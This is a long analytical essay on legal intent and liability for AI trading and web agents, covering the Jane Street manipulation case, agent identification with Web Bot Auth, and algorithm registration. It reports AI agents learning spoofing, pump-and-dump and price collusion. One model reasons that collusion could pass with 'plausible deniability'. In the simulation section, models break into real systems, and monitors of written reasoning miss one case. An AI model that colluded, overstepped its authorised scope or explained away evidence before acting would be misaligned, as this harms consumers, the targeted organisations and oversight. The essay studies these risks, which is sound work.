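The most prominent current dispute over genuine trades is in India. On 3 July 2025 the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused four companies in the US trading group Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of twelve banks' shares. The regulator barred them from the market and impounded 48.43 billion rupees (about $500 million) that it considered unlawful gains (SEBI, 2025).

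The alleged profits came from options on the index. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. On the day an option expires, the closing level of the index determines what it pays. SEBI looked most closely at 17 January 2024, an expiry day when trading in Bank Nifty options was worth 353 times as much as trading in the underlying shares. Anyone who could move the share prices could therefore change prices in the much larger options market.

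According to SEBI, Jane Street bought 4,370 crore rupees' worth of the banks' shares and related futures that morning. In the first eight minutes the index rose by more than 600 points, or about 1.3%. During the morning the firm also bought puts and sold calls, which together amounted to a bet of 32,115 crore rupees that the index would fall, 7.3 times the size of its share and futures purchases. From 11:49 it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell.

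Moneylife's *Jane Street Accused of Massively Rigging India’s Derivatives Market* (2025) reports the day's results from SEBI's order. Jane Street lost 61.6 crore rupees on shares and futures and made 735 crore on options, nearly twelve times as much. SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days, and the share and futures trades lost 199.7 crore rupees over all 15. Fischel and Ross would have predicted a loss on those trades, but if SEBI is right, the losses made a much larger profit on options possible.

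SEBI alleges a second tactic, which it calls "extended marking the close". On 10 July 2024, Jane Street held a bet of 44,154 crore rupees on a fall in the index, and in the last hour of trading it sold about 2,800 crore rupees' worth of shares and futures. The timing matters because the options' final value depends on average share prices over the last half-hour. SEBI identified two more such days for Bank Nifty, and in May 2025 it saw Jane Street buying late in the day while holding bets on a rise in another index.

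### Manipulation or arbitrage

Jane Street denies manipulating the market and describes its trading as legitimate arbitrage that helps keep markets efficient, according to Global Trading's *SEBI draws the line between trading prowess and market manipulation*. Arbitrage means profiting from a difference between two prices for effectively the same thing. Suppose option prices imply that the index is worth 47,200, while the banks' shares add up to 47,000. A firm can buy the shares, sell the index through options, and collect the difference whichever way the index moves. On this view, buying shares and betting against the index on the same morning are parts of the same trade.

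The sizes of the two positions are a problem for this explanation, because the two halves of an arbitrage should roughly match. The options position was more than seven times as large as the share position, and most of it was an unprotected bet on a fall. Even if Jane Street could not buy enough shares to match its options, one would expect it to keep the shares it had. By SEBI's figures, it instead began selling them before noon and kept increasing its bet on a fall until nearly two o'clock.

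In a letter to SEBI in August 2024, Jane Street said the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta". Delta measures how much a position gains or loses when the index moves. Selling shares while betting on a fall would normally increase that exposure. The firm may have other positions or calculations that explain the trades, and no tribunal has yet ruled on whether it manipulated the index.

SEBI inferred the firm's purpose mainly from the trading data. It found no "plausible economic rationale" for such heavy buying and rapid selling apart from the effect on the options. Coscia's prosecutors had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, but SEBI only had to find manipulation more likely than not, a standard it called "preponderance of probability". Kansal (2025), in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, warns that the order may make it harder to distinguish manipulation from aggressive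 arbitrage.

Alex Gerko, who runs the rival trading firm XTX Markets, has suggested drawing that line by imagining the same strategy at a hundredth of the size. Arbitrage should then earn more relative to its risk, because smaller trades move prices less, while a strategy that works by pushing the index would stop working. Gerko also testified at Coscia's trial that XTX had probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars" to Coscia's trading.

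Gerko's test is appealing because it depends on how the profit arises rather than on what the trader was thinking. It isn't perfect, since some honest strategies need a certain size to cover their fixed costs. Applying it to Jane Street would also require a reliable estimate of how far the firm's purchases moved the index, which the firm disputes. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the appeal tribunal that the index's shares had risen when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Such examples would weaken SEBI's case, because its inference about purpose relies heavily on the effect of the trades. They would not disprove intent, since an attempt to move prices can fail.

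### What earlier reviews found, and where the appeal stands

Jane Street also says that two official reviews had already found no evidence of manipulation. The National Stock Exchange (NSE), where the trading took place, finished its report in November 2024, and SEBI's own surveillance department finished one in December. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, reports that both covered January 2023 to April 2024. That period includes 17 January 2024, the day at the centre of SEBI's order, but not the alleged tactics at the close in July 2024 and May 2025. If Jane Street describes the reports accurately, specialists reached opposite conclusions about the same months of trading.

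In December 2024, after a complaint, SEBI set up a team from several departments. Two months later, at SEBI's request, the NSE warned Jane Street to avoid large options positions and manipulative trading patterns. SEBI regards the firm's trades of May 2025 as a cynical breach of that warning. Jane Street's lawyers say that the firm stopped trading for a few weeks, asked what "large" meant and resumed when it got no answer. Business Standard's *Jane Street to SAT* (2026) reports that they also said SEBI's team had been using a figure of 500 crore rupees in its own report. If SEBI had published that figure as a limit, Jane Street would have known whether it was complying, and nobody would have needed to establish the firm's purpose.

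The trading ban ended once Jane Street had paid the 4,843 crore rupees into an escrow account, under the terms in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). Deccan Chronicle reported that the firm had still not resumed trading in India by October 2026. In its appeal to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, Jane Street is asking for the exchange's order logs, including the names of its counterparties, and for SEBI's correspondence with the NSE.

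SEBI calls this a "fishing" inquiry. It says it has handed over everything it relied on, and that the names are irrelevant because it has not accused anyone else of collusion. That argument is not entirely persuasive, because SEBI also accuses Jane Street of enticing small investors to trade at misleading prices, and the names could show who was on the other side of those trades.

SEBI also told the tribunal that Jane Street should explain the strategy and reasons behind its trades instead of asking for more documents, according to Business Today's *Sebi tells SAT that Jane Street has enough data to respond* (2026). The request is natural, since the firm knows why it traded and SEBI can only infer the reasons, but it means asking the accused for the kind of evidence that Coscia's programmer gave to prosecutors. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, as Business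 Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports, and SEBI's lawyers say the case is still at the investigative stage.

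## Intent when software makes the choice

If a firm trains trading software by rewarding it for profit, the software may learn that large orders can move a price even when they are never filled. Its records could then look like Michael Coscia's, even though no person planned what it did.

Suppose a user owns 2,000 shares in a small company and tells an AI agent to sell them today at the best price it can get. The agent places several large buy orders, the price rises, and the agent sells the shares and cancels the buy orders. The US spoofing ban applies only if someone intended to cancel the buy orders when placing them, and the user didn't know they existed.

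### Manipulation and collusion that nobody programmed

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. Their program traded one simulated share over 21 steps, starting with no holdings and required to finish with none. Its only inputs were the time, its holdings and the price, with no information about how its trades affected that price. Early in training it bought and sold without a clear pattern. After 500 practice rounds it bought throughout the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last, a pattern known as pump and dump. This can be profitable in the simulated market because many small purchases raise the price more than one large sale lowers it. Fischel and Ross had thought such an imbalance would be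 hard to arrange.

In 1,000 test runs, the strategy made a small but statistically significant profit at low and medium volatility. It made no significant profit at the highest level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues had based on Microsoft's share price. The set-up also steered the program towards manipulation, because a trader who must end with no shares can expect to profit in this experiment only by moving the price. When the researchers reversed a sign in the scoring formula, the program learned to sell first instead. The experiment is good evidence that software can discover manipulation when it is profitable, but weak evidence about how often it is profitable in real markets.

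*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which a program trained only to maximise profit began spoofing, provided it could place and cancel orders. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises a 2022 study by Shearer and colleagues in which a program trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

Programs can also learn to collude, which here means keeping profits above the competitive level by holding back from competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading programs that knew an asset's true value and separately learned how aggressively to trade on it. The programs never communicated, yet they earned more than they would have under competition. In markets with little random trading and fairly inefficient prices, they sustained these profits through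 punishment, going back to competing hard if the price strayed far from its usual level. In other markets there was no punishment. Each program stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses, so it never learned that aggressive trades would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues call this collusion by "artificial stupidity". The programs took at least 20 million or so rounds to reach stable strategies, so a firm would probably have to train them in a simulator.

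Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) had four of them set prices for competing firms over 200 rounds, with 20 repetitions for each mix of models. The instructions asked each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Each unit cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist controlling all four firms would have charged 2.05. Lee measured collusion on a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit). Markets run entirely by Claude models reached 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT markets gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

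When every firm charged 2.05, a firm could have raised its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. Even so, high prices don't prove that the agents had a strategy for punishing undercutters. In mixed markets that had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. The models tested were also each company's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

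Some agents have discussed collusion in writing. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a June 2026 post by the testing company Andon Labs, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 running a simulated vending-machine business alongside competitors. The model wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it reasoned that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with plausible deniability, and then colluded. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that a later model, Opus 5, also recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law before moving towards something similar.

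Profit-seeking agents don't always behave this way. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave two Claude models legitimate trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions, and its surveillance rules flagged no spoofing patterns. Every alert was a self-match, in which an agent's new order traded against another of its own. Self-matching deliberately to make a market look busy is a form of manipulation called wash trading, but these self-matches may just have been careless. When the researchers separately asked one of the models to design a spoofing strategy, it refused in all 240 rounds.

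### Whose intent might count

Like every seller, the user who went to lunch wanted a good price, which isn't an intent to deceive. The answer would change if the user had asked for decoy orders, or had read the agent's log and let it carry on. The wording of an ordinary instruction is much weaker evidence of intent. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses an experiment with two innocuous prompts for pricing agents, one stressing long-run profit and the other adding that lower prices can increase sales. The first produced substantially higher prices, an effect few users could foresee, even though agents given that prompt already understood that lower prices sell more.

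In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine someone who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection. Three months later two FBI agents arrive, because the assistant and the programs it enlisted have been using nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. The user approved the goal of a faster connection without knowing how the software would achieve it.

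**The developer.** Coscia asked for a decoy, but a developer who trains a model chooses what to reward and may not foresee the tactic the model learns. The developer's design choices can still be evidence of intent. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that programs using Q-learning, the method in Dou's experiments, reach high prices when their designers coordinate the settings, but stay close to competitive prices when each designer chooses settings independently. The paper proposes requiring firms under investigation to show that they tuned their software for their own benefit alone. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that some other learning methods settled on competitive prices, so the choice of method also matters.

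But a firm can end up with a manipulative program without wanting one. If it trains twenty versions and keeps the most profitable, it may pick the one that spoofs, and an honest firm would also keep the most profitable version. Design is even weaker evidence of intent for a general-purpose model, whose developer may never have thought about share trading.

**The deployer** is the business that puts the agent to work, such as a brokerage that offers it to customers. It can see orders from many accounts and can test the agent first. A brokerage could repeat the experiment by Nandi and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5, working as a market maker, traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut this to 2 in 30, and a filter that rejected self-trading orders cut it to none. The filter and the limits that came with it also reduced the agent's useful trading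 by about 15%, so the brokerage would have a commercial reason to leave them off. If it did so after seeing these results, it would struggle to claim that it hadn't expected the agent to trade with itself.

Knowing that something will happen is still not the same as intending it. DRW's traders knew that their bids would raise the settlement price, but they won their case. A brokerage can likewise know that its agent will spoof in about one sale in a thousand without wanting it to spoof in any of them.

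**The software.** Fable 5's remark about plausible deniability would be strong evidence of intent if an employee had written it in an email. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its action, and simpler programs like the one Tsaknaki and colleagues trained don't produce written reasoning. Courts would also have to accept that software can be a wrongdoer, but the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool.

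Arbel and colleagues propose applying the law more directly to AI systems through an "algorithmic corporation" that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the risk of losing them might deter it whether or not it has a mind. The proposal could work for compensation, but it would not help a court decide whether the agent intended to cancel an order.

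### Whether the law can do without a guilty person

When Dou and colleagues published their results, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asked how there could be wrongdoing without intent. There may have been none, and the programs may simply have traded well, but buyers who pay a cartel's price are just as badly off when software arrives at it on its own. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that competition law misses this harm where it forbids only explicit agreements, because learning programs can keep prices high without one. An intent requirement also gives firms a reason not to examine what their software does. A trader who writes down a decoy strategy risks prison, but a firm that rewards its software for profit without checking how it trades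 may get the same strategy at less risk.

One way the law holds people responsible for harm they did not intend is through **recklessness**, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. After Dodd-Frank, the CFTC adopted a general rule against manipulative and fraudulent schemes that covers reckless conduct. But it said in 2013 that violating the spoofing ban requires something beyond recklessness. A firm that ignored warnings about its agent might therefore break the general rule but not the spoofing ban. Experiments like those above make it harder for a firm to claim it did not know of the risk.

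**Negligent supervision** requires even less, because a firm can be liable for failing to take reasonable care. US futures firms have a duty to supervise how their staff and agents handle accounts, and Citigroup's 2017 spoofing settlement also covered failures to supervise. It is harder to decide what care is reasonable for an AI agent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that telling language-model sellers to avoid collusion pushed prices almost down to cost. But Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in a different kind of market, where a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion and outside enforcement did. A firm that adds one sentence to its prompt and never checks the results has probably not taken reasonable care.

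The remaining reply is **attribution to the firm**. When employees act at work for their employer's benefit, US law often treats both their acts and their intent as the employer's. Extending this to software is appealing because the firm chose the software and keeps the profits. But an employee has an intent that courts can attribute to the firm, and software may have none. Legislators could address this by telling courts to treat an agent's orders as if a human trader had placed them, and to infer a purpose from their pattern. That seems fair as a basis for fines, but it would be a poor basis for imprisoning someone, because the court would be punishing a person for a plan that nobody made.

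### Rules about effects

The main alternative is to define the offence by what the act does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, comes close to this. Under Article 12, a trade or order is manipulative if it gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or secures an abnormal or artificial price, or is likely to do either. A regulator could therefore pursue the lunchtime share sale by showing that the large orders gave misleading signals about demand, without finding out who or what had thought of them.

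Article 12 also contains a defence. The trader must both establish legitimate reasons for the trade or order and show that it conformed to an accepted market practice, so good intentions alone are not enough. *Article 13 Accepted market practices* allows national authorities to establish such practices after considering set criteria.

The words "legitimate reasons" make purpose relevant again, but they change who has to prove it. In a US spoofing case, the government has to prove an intent to cancel, whereas a European firm that relies on the defence has to prove that its own reasons were legitimate. If nobody knows why the software placed an order, the US case and the European defence probably both fail. The European rule therefore encourages firms to find out what their software is doing and keep records of it. But it is hard on an honest firm whose model is too complex to explain, since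 "the software found that this worked" is unlikely to count as a legitimate reason.

Purpose also affects whether a signal is misleading. An order for 10,000 shares gives a false picture of demand only if the trader doesn't want the shares. A regulator can look at outward evidence, such as whether the order had a realistic chance of trading, but most of market makers' honest orders also go unfilled. A separate 2014 EU directive on criminal penalties explicitly returns to intent, requiring member states to make market manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

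Damage to a computer is easier to define without mentioning purpose. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel engineer had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel told Hamidi to stop and tried to block the messages, but he got round the blocks. Intel then sued for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property. The California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired their working, and did not threaten to do so. The court did not count the time employees spent reading the emails or the time Intel spent trying to block them. It did not need to decide why Hamidi had sent them.

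This rule would allow a reseller's forty orders as well as a shopper's single order, since neither strains the server. It also works badly for harm that many agents cause together. If 100,000 users' agents each check a price every minute, the site may become very slow even though no single agent has done measurable damage.

### Models that were told they were in a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems during a test. Each model was attempting a standard exercise that measures hacking ability, and its instructions told it to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions also said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

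The models had been assigned to break into computers, so whether anything had gone wrong depended on whose computer they broke into. In July, Anthropic said the incidents appeared closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

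The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. Researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, when they added stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. The model stopped taking its original route only when the evidence plainly stated that the computer was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

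A human security tester who sincerely believed that a network was fake would have a good argument against a charge of knowingly breaking into a real one. A tester who had spent hours explaining away evidence that the network was real would have a much weaker argument. Mythos 5's conduct looks more like the second tester's, though Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

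Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The instructions had not listed which systems were in scope. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A rule based on intent might judge the two models differently, but applying it took experiments that only someone with access to the models could run.

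The intrusion was just as real for the affected organisations whatever the model believed. A rule based on harm or supervision would focus instead on Anthropic, which was both developer and deployer. The company had reported milder forms of this behaviour before, but its pre-release tests had not revealed anything so severe. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the four incidents. Poor isolation does not explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

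Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One set, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

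## Registration that identifies the operator

When software makes the choices, it can be hard to tell whose purpose an act served, if anyone's. It is often easier to find out who must answer for the act. Identification here means connecting an act to a person or company that can explain it, stop it and pay for the damage.

A number plate identifies who is responsible for a car. It leads the police to the registered keeper, but it doesn't show whether the driver has passed a test, where the car is going or whether it will be used in a robbery. Likewise, if a retailer can verify that a shopping agent comes from OpenAI's servers, it knows whom to complain to. It still doesn't know whether anyone has vetted and approved the agent, or whether the agent's user wants to buy one console or forty.

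It also matters what the identifier refers to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, an agent configured from it, a single running copy, and the authority that a person or company has delegated to it. A retailer whose forty consoles went to one garage needs to identify the last of these, because it wants the customer's name. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity, and the gaps were worst where one agent passes work to another. They also cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. A company that uses shared keys may struggle to work out which of its agents placed an order.

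### How Web Bot Auth works

The main technical proposal for the web is Web Bot Auth, which OpenAI's cloud browser uses to sign its requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote it for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards. The draft is dated 1 September 2026 and may still change.

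The system uses pairs of keys. An operator keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which lets anybody check a signature but not make one. A visit then goes as follows:

1. The operator puts its public keys in a file on a website it controls.
2. The agent adds three fields to its request. One gives the URL where the keys are. Another lists what the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and which key made it. The last contains the signature.
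3. The site fetches the keys from that URL, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The site picks out the right key and checks the signature against the request.
5. The site records the request as verified, invalid or unverified, and decides what to do with it. "Unverified" covers cases such as a key file that would not load.

The URL is the identifier. A site can count, cap, or block requests by URL, as it now does by IP address. The URL stays the same when the agent changes IP addresses or the operator changes its keys, so the operator keeps its reputation. A reseller's bot can copy OpenAI's self-description, but if it gives OpenAI's URL without OpenAI's private key, it fails at step 4.

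At a minimum, the signature covers the name of the site and the URL of the keys, so anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a digest of the request's contents. A shop selling consoles would be wise to ask for both, because otherwise a valid signature doesn't show that the signer ordered a console.

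According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that URL signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission to make the request. The protocol doesn't try to stop an agent from abandoning its URL and setting up another, because it is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. If someone steals a key, the operator can only remove it from the file and wait for sites to refresh their copies, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example. Xu and Li note that a scripted program can use an agent's identity, so a signature also doesn't prove that a language model is making the request.

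Web Bot Auth therefore lets a site recognise a visitor it has dealt with before, but it does not identify who is responsible for that visitor. This hardly matters when the URL belongs to a famous company. But if someone registered the domain last week through a service that hides the owner's name, the site can verify the signature and still not know who operates the bot.

A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a card on which an operator can give its name, a contact address, the purpose of its bot and the request rate to expect. Operators fill in the card themselves and may leave almost all of it blank. The card would help a site reach the owner of a badly configured crawler, but it would do little against a reseller, who could list the bot's purpose as "personal shopping".

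### Lists of recognised bots

A site still has to decide which URLs to trust, and many sites leave that to the company that filters their traffic. Cloudflare keeps one list of "verified bots", which act for the company that owns them, and another of "signed agents", which generally act for whoever is using them. Operators apply through a form. When Lee announced the signed-agent list in August 2025, the first four entries were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

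The choice of signer matters even for Cloudflare's own services. Its remote browser, Browser Rendering, can't be a verified bot because customers direct it. URL Scanner, a Cloudflare service that runs on the same browser, can be one because a single team directs its traffic and it signs with its own identity.

A platform could extend this to its customers by giving each of them a key. A shop that caught a reseller could then block that customer and keep serving the others. When the whole platform shares one key, the shop has to either block all of them or complain to the platform. The draft standard allows a request to carry two signatures, for example from Alice's agent and from the remote browser it is using. Together they would show that the browser forwarded the agent's request, but not that Alice authorized the agent to act for her.

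### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the best survey so far and covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven published stable self-descriptions and IP addresses that a site could check. Six used descriptions like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so they resembled ordinary visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented policy of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

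These figures describe what companies documented, which may differ from what their agents did. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Thirteen of the agents are business tools, and many of these spend little time on other people's websites. The count of one signer is consistent with Cloudflare's list of four, since the other three were not in the sample.

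Adoption has increased since then. OpenAI's newer cloud browser signs its requests. TollBit (2026), a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported in April that Google's agent identifies itself, publishes its IP addresses and is experimenting with Web Bot Auth. But it generally ignores robots.txt, because Google treats its visits as the user's own. Identifying an agent therefore doesn't ensure that it will follow a site's instructions.

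*Non-human traffic has overtaken human traffic* (Hulea, 2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Akamai, Vercel and Shopify among the companies that have built in support for the system, but it doesn't give a source for each one. Support from companies that check signatures doesn't show how many agents send them, and no later edition of the Index has repeated the count.

### Bills that would make identification compulsory

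Some lawmakers want to replace voluntary labels with mandatory ones. New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 5 June 2026. The bill needs Governor Kathy Hochul's approval to become law, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a crawler that visits a covered news site must name its software, the version and the company behind it, and disclose every way the content could be used. Violations could cost up to $15,000 a day, according to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026).

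The duty to name the company is clear enough. The duty to list every possible use suits a search crawler, whose owner knows its purpose, but not an assistant that opens an article at a user's request, because the user may want a summary, a translation or a quotation for a school essay. A cautious developer would list everything, so the publisher would learn almost nothing from the list.

A federal bill, H.R. 9915, applies beyond news sites. It would prohibit two things, which the lawyer Evan Brown (2026) quotes in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*: using a stealth bot in a way reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a site's "technical or commercial operation", and intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI. *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots* (Daly and Noble, 2026) reports that three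 members of the House introduced the bill in July 2026 and that Senators Wicker and Luján followed with a Senate version.

The bill mixes several kinds of rule. The first prohibition combines a rule about disguise with a test of likely effects, and the word "commercial" could extend that test well beyond overloaded servers, perhaps to an assistant whose summaries draw readers away from a newspaper. The second prohibition depends on intent and requires no harm. If an agent runs inside Chromium and sends Chromium's normal self-description to a site that has asked it to name itself, the developer would say this was only to make pages display properly, and the site's operator would call it concealment. A court would have to decide what the developer intended by leaving the description unchanged.

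### Registering trading algorithms

Financial regulators have more experience with compulsory identification, and they started from a better position because exchanges already know which firm sent each order. Regulators also try to identify the program that generated the order.

Since January 2018, the European Union has required any firm that trades by algorithm to notify its own national regulator and the regulator responsible for the exchange. The firm's order records must include an identifier for any algorithm that decided to trade and for any that carried out the order. The firm assigns these identifiers itself, and each must always refer to the same program code or strategy. Regulators don't approve algorithms in advance, but they can ask the firm to describe its strategies and the limits on them.

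Such a code would have helped in the case against Michael Coscia by showing directly that one program was placing both the small orders and the large ones, though not why. Prosecutors learned the reason from the man who wrote the software.

SEBI, India's securities regulator, issued rules in February 2025 for algorithms that ordinary investors use. Exchanges must approve each algorithm and give it an identifier that appears on every order it places. Companies that sell algorithms must enrol with an exchange and work through a broker, who must handle complaints and watch for prohibited activity. Investors who write their own programs must register them only if the programs exceed the exchanges' threshold of ten orders a second. Orders must also come from a fixed internet address that the broker has on file.

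The Indian scheme combines identification with approval. Its rules are stricter for "black box" algorithms, whose workings the investor cannot see. Their sellers must register as research analysts, keep a report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. These requirements would be awkward for an AI agent built on a language model, which has no fixed logic to describe and whose developer may update it every few weeks.

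In November 2015 the US CFTC proposed Regulation AT, short for "automated trading", but it never took effect. Firms that used algorithms to trade their own money through a direct connection to an exchange would have had to register with the agency, test their software and put limits on it. They would also have had to keep their source code ready for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly to the last requirement because the code is often their most valuable asset and a leak could ruin them. A revised version in 2016 confined registration to firms trading an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, and required either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval before officials could see the code. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and instead adopted broad principles requiring exchanges to have rules to prevent and detect disruption from electronic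 trading.

| | European Union | SEBI's retail rules | Regulation AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes forward | Firms that trade by algorithm | Sellers of algorithms, and investors whose own programs are fast | Firms trading their own money over a direct connection |
| Advance approval of each algorithm | No | Yes, by the exchange | No |
| What officials can learn about the program | A description, on request | The approved logic, or a report on a black box | The source code |
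| Evidence of results | One broadly favourable review | Very little so far | None, because it never took effect |

There is little evidence on how well these rules work. The EU's markets authority reviewed the European rules on algorithmic trading in 2021 and found no fundamental problems, but it assessed the whole package, including testing and risk limits, and didn't measure how much manipulation the codes had prevented or exposed. SEBI postponed its rules more than once and set April 2026 for full compliance, which leaves little time for results. The fate of Regulation AT is better evidence about source code than about registration, because a firm can identify itself without revealing its secrets.

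The disputes over DRW and Jane Street suggest a limit on what any of these schemes could achieve. In both, the regulator knew early on whose trades it was looking at. It therefore knew whom to question, but identification didn't settle the argument, which was about what the trades were for.

### When registration keeps abusers out

Registration can deter abuse, as well as help after it happens, if it makes abuse unprofitable but keeps honest use worthwhile. Suppose a shop lets each registered identity buy one console. An abuser earns $40 from each identity, and an honest user values the console at $15 more than its price.

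A registration fee cannot separate the abuser from the honest user, because it has to exceed $40 to deter the abuser and anything above $15 deters the honest user. This problem will be common wherever abuse pays better than honest use.

Suppose the shop instead asks for a $45 bond, which it returns after a month unless it finds evidence of abuse. It catches 90% of abusers and wrongly keeps the bond of 2% of honest users. An abuser loses $40.50 on average (90% of $45), slightly more than the $40 gain. An honest user loses $0.90 on average, leaving $14.10 of the $15 benefit.

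The bond works only if the shop can recognize abuse afterwards. Abuse and honest use may look identical at checkout as long as the shop can tell them apart within the month, for instance because forty deliveries have gone to the same garage. If they still look alike when the shop has to return the money, it will keep the bonds of both groups equally often, and the bond becomes a fee. In general, a suitable bond exists only if the ratio of abusers' chance of forfeiting it to honest users' chance is greater than the ratio of their gains. Here, abusers must be more than 40/15, or about 2.7, times as likely to forfeit it.

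| Abusers who forfeit | Honest users who forfeit | Bond needed to deter abuse | Average cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | just over $44 | $0.89 |
| 50% | 2% | just over $80 | $1.60 |
| 10% | 2% | just over $400 | $8 |
| 10% | 5% | just over $400 | $20, so honest users leave |

Even the third row looks better than it is. Few people would tie up $400 for a month to gain $15, and people with little money couldn't. The calculations also apply only to people who care just about the average outcome, and a nervous shopper may refuse a 2% chance of losing $400. Someone other than the shop should probably decide who forfeits the money, since a shop that keeps it profits from each accusation.

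The limit of one console per identity is essential. Under this limit, a reseller who wants forty consoles must put down $1,800 and can expect to lose $1,620 of that, against a gain of $1,600. If one identity could buy all forty, the reseller would risk $45 to make $1,600.

Web Bot Auth involves no bond, so an abuser risks losing only its URL. If a new domain costs $10 and lasts long enough to earn $40, the abuser still makes $30 per domain. A large developer would lose far more than any one abuse could earn, because its URL has the goodwill of every site that admits its agents. Its reputation therefore acts as a bond. But a reseller who rents the developer's agent risks only a subscription, unless the developer can identify its customers and is willing to remove them. A new developer has no reputation to lose, so sites have less reason to trust it, even if it is honest.

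### The case for staying anonymous

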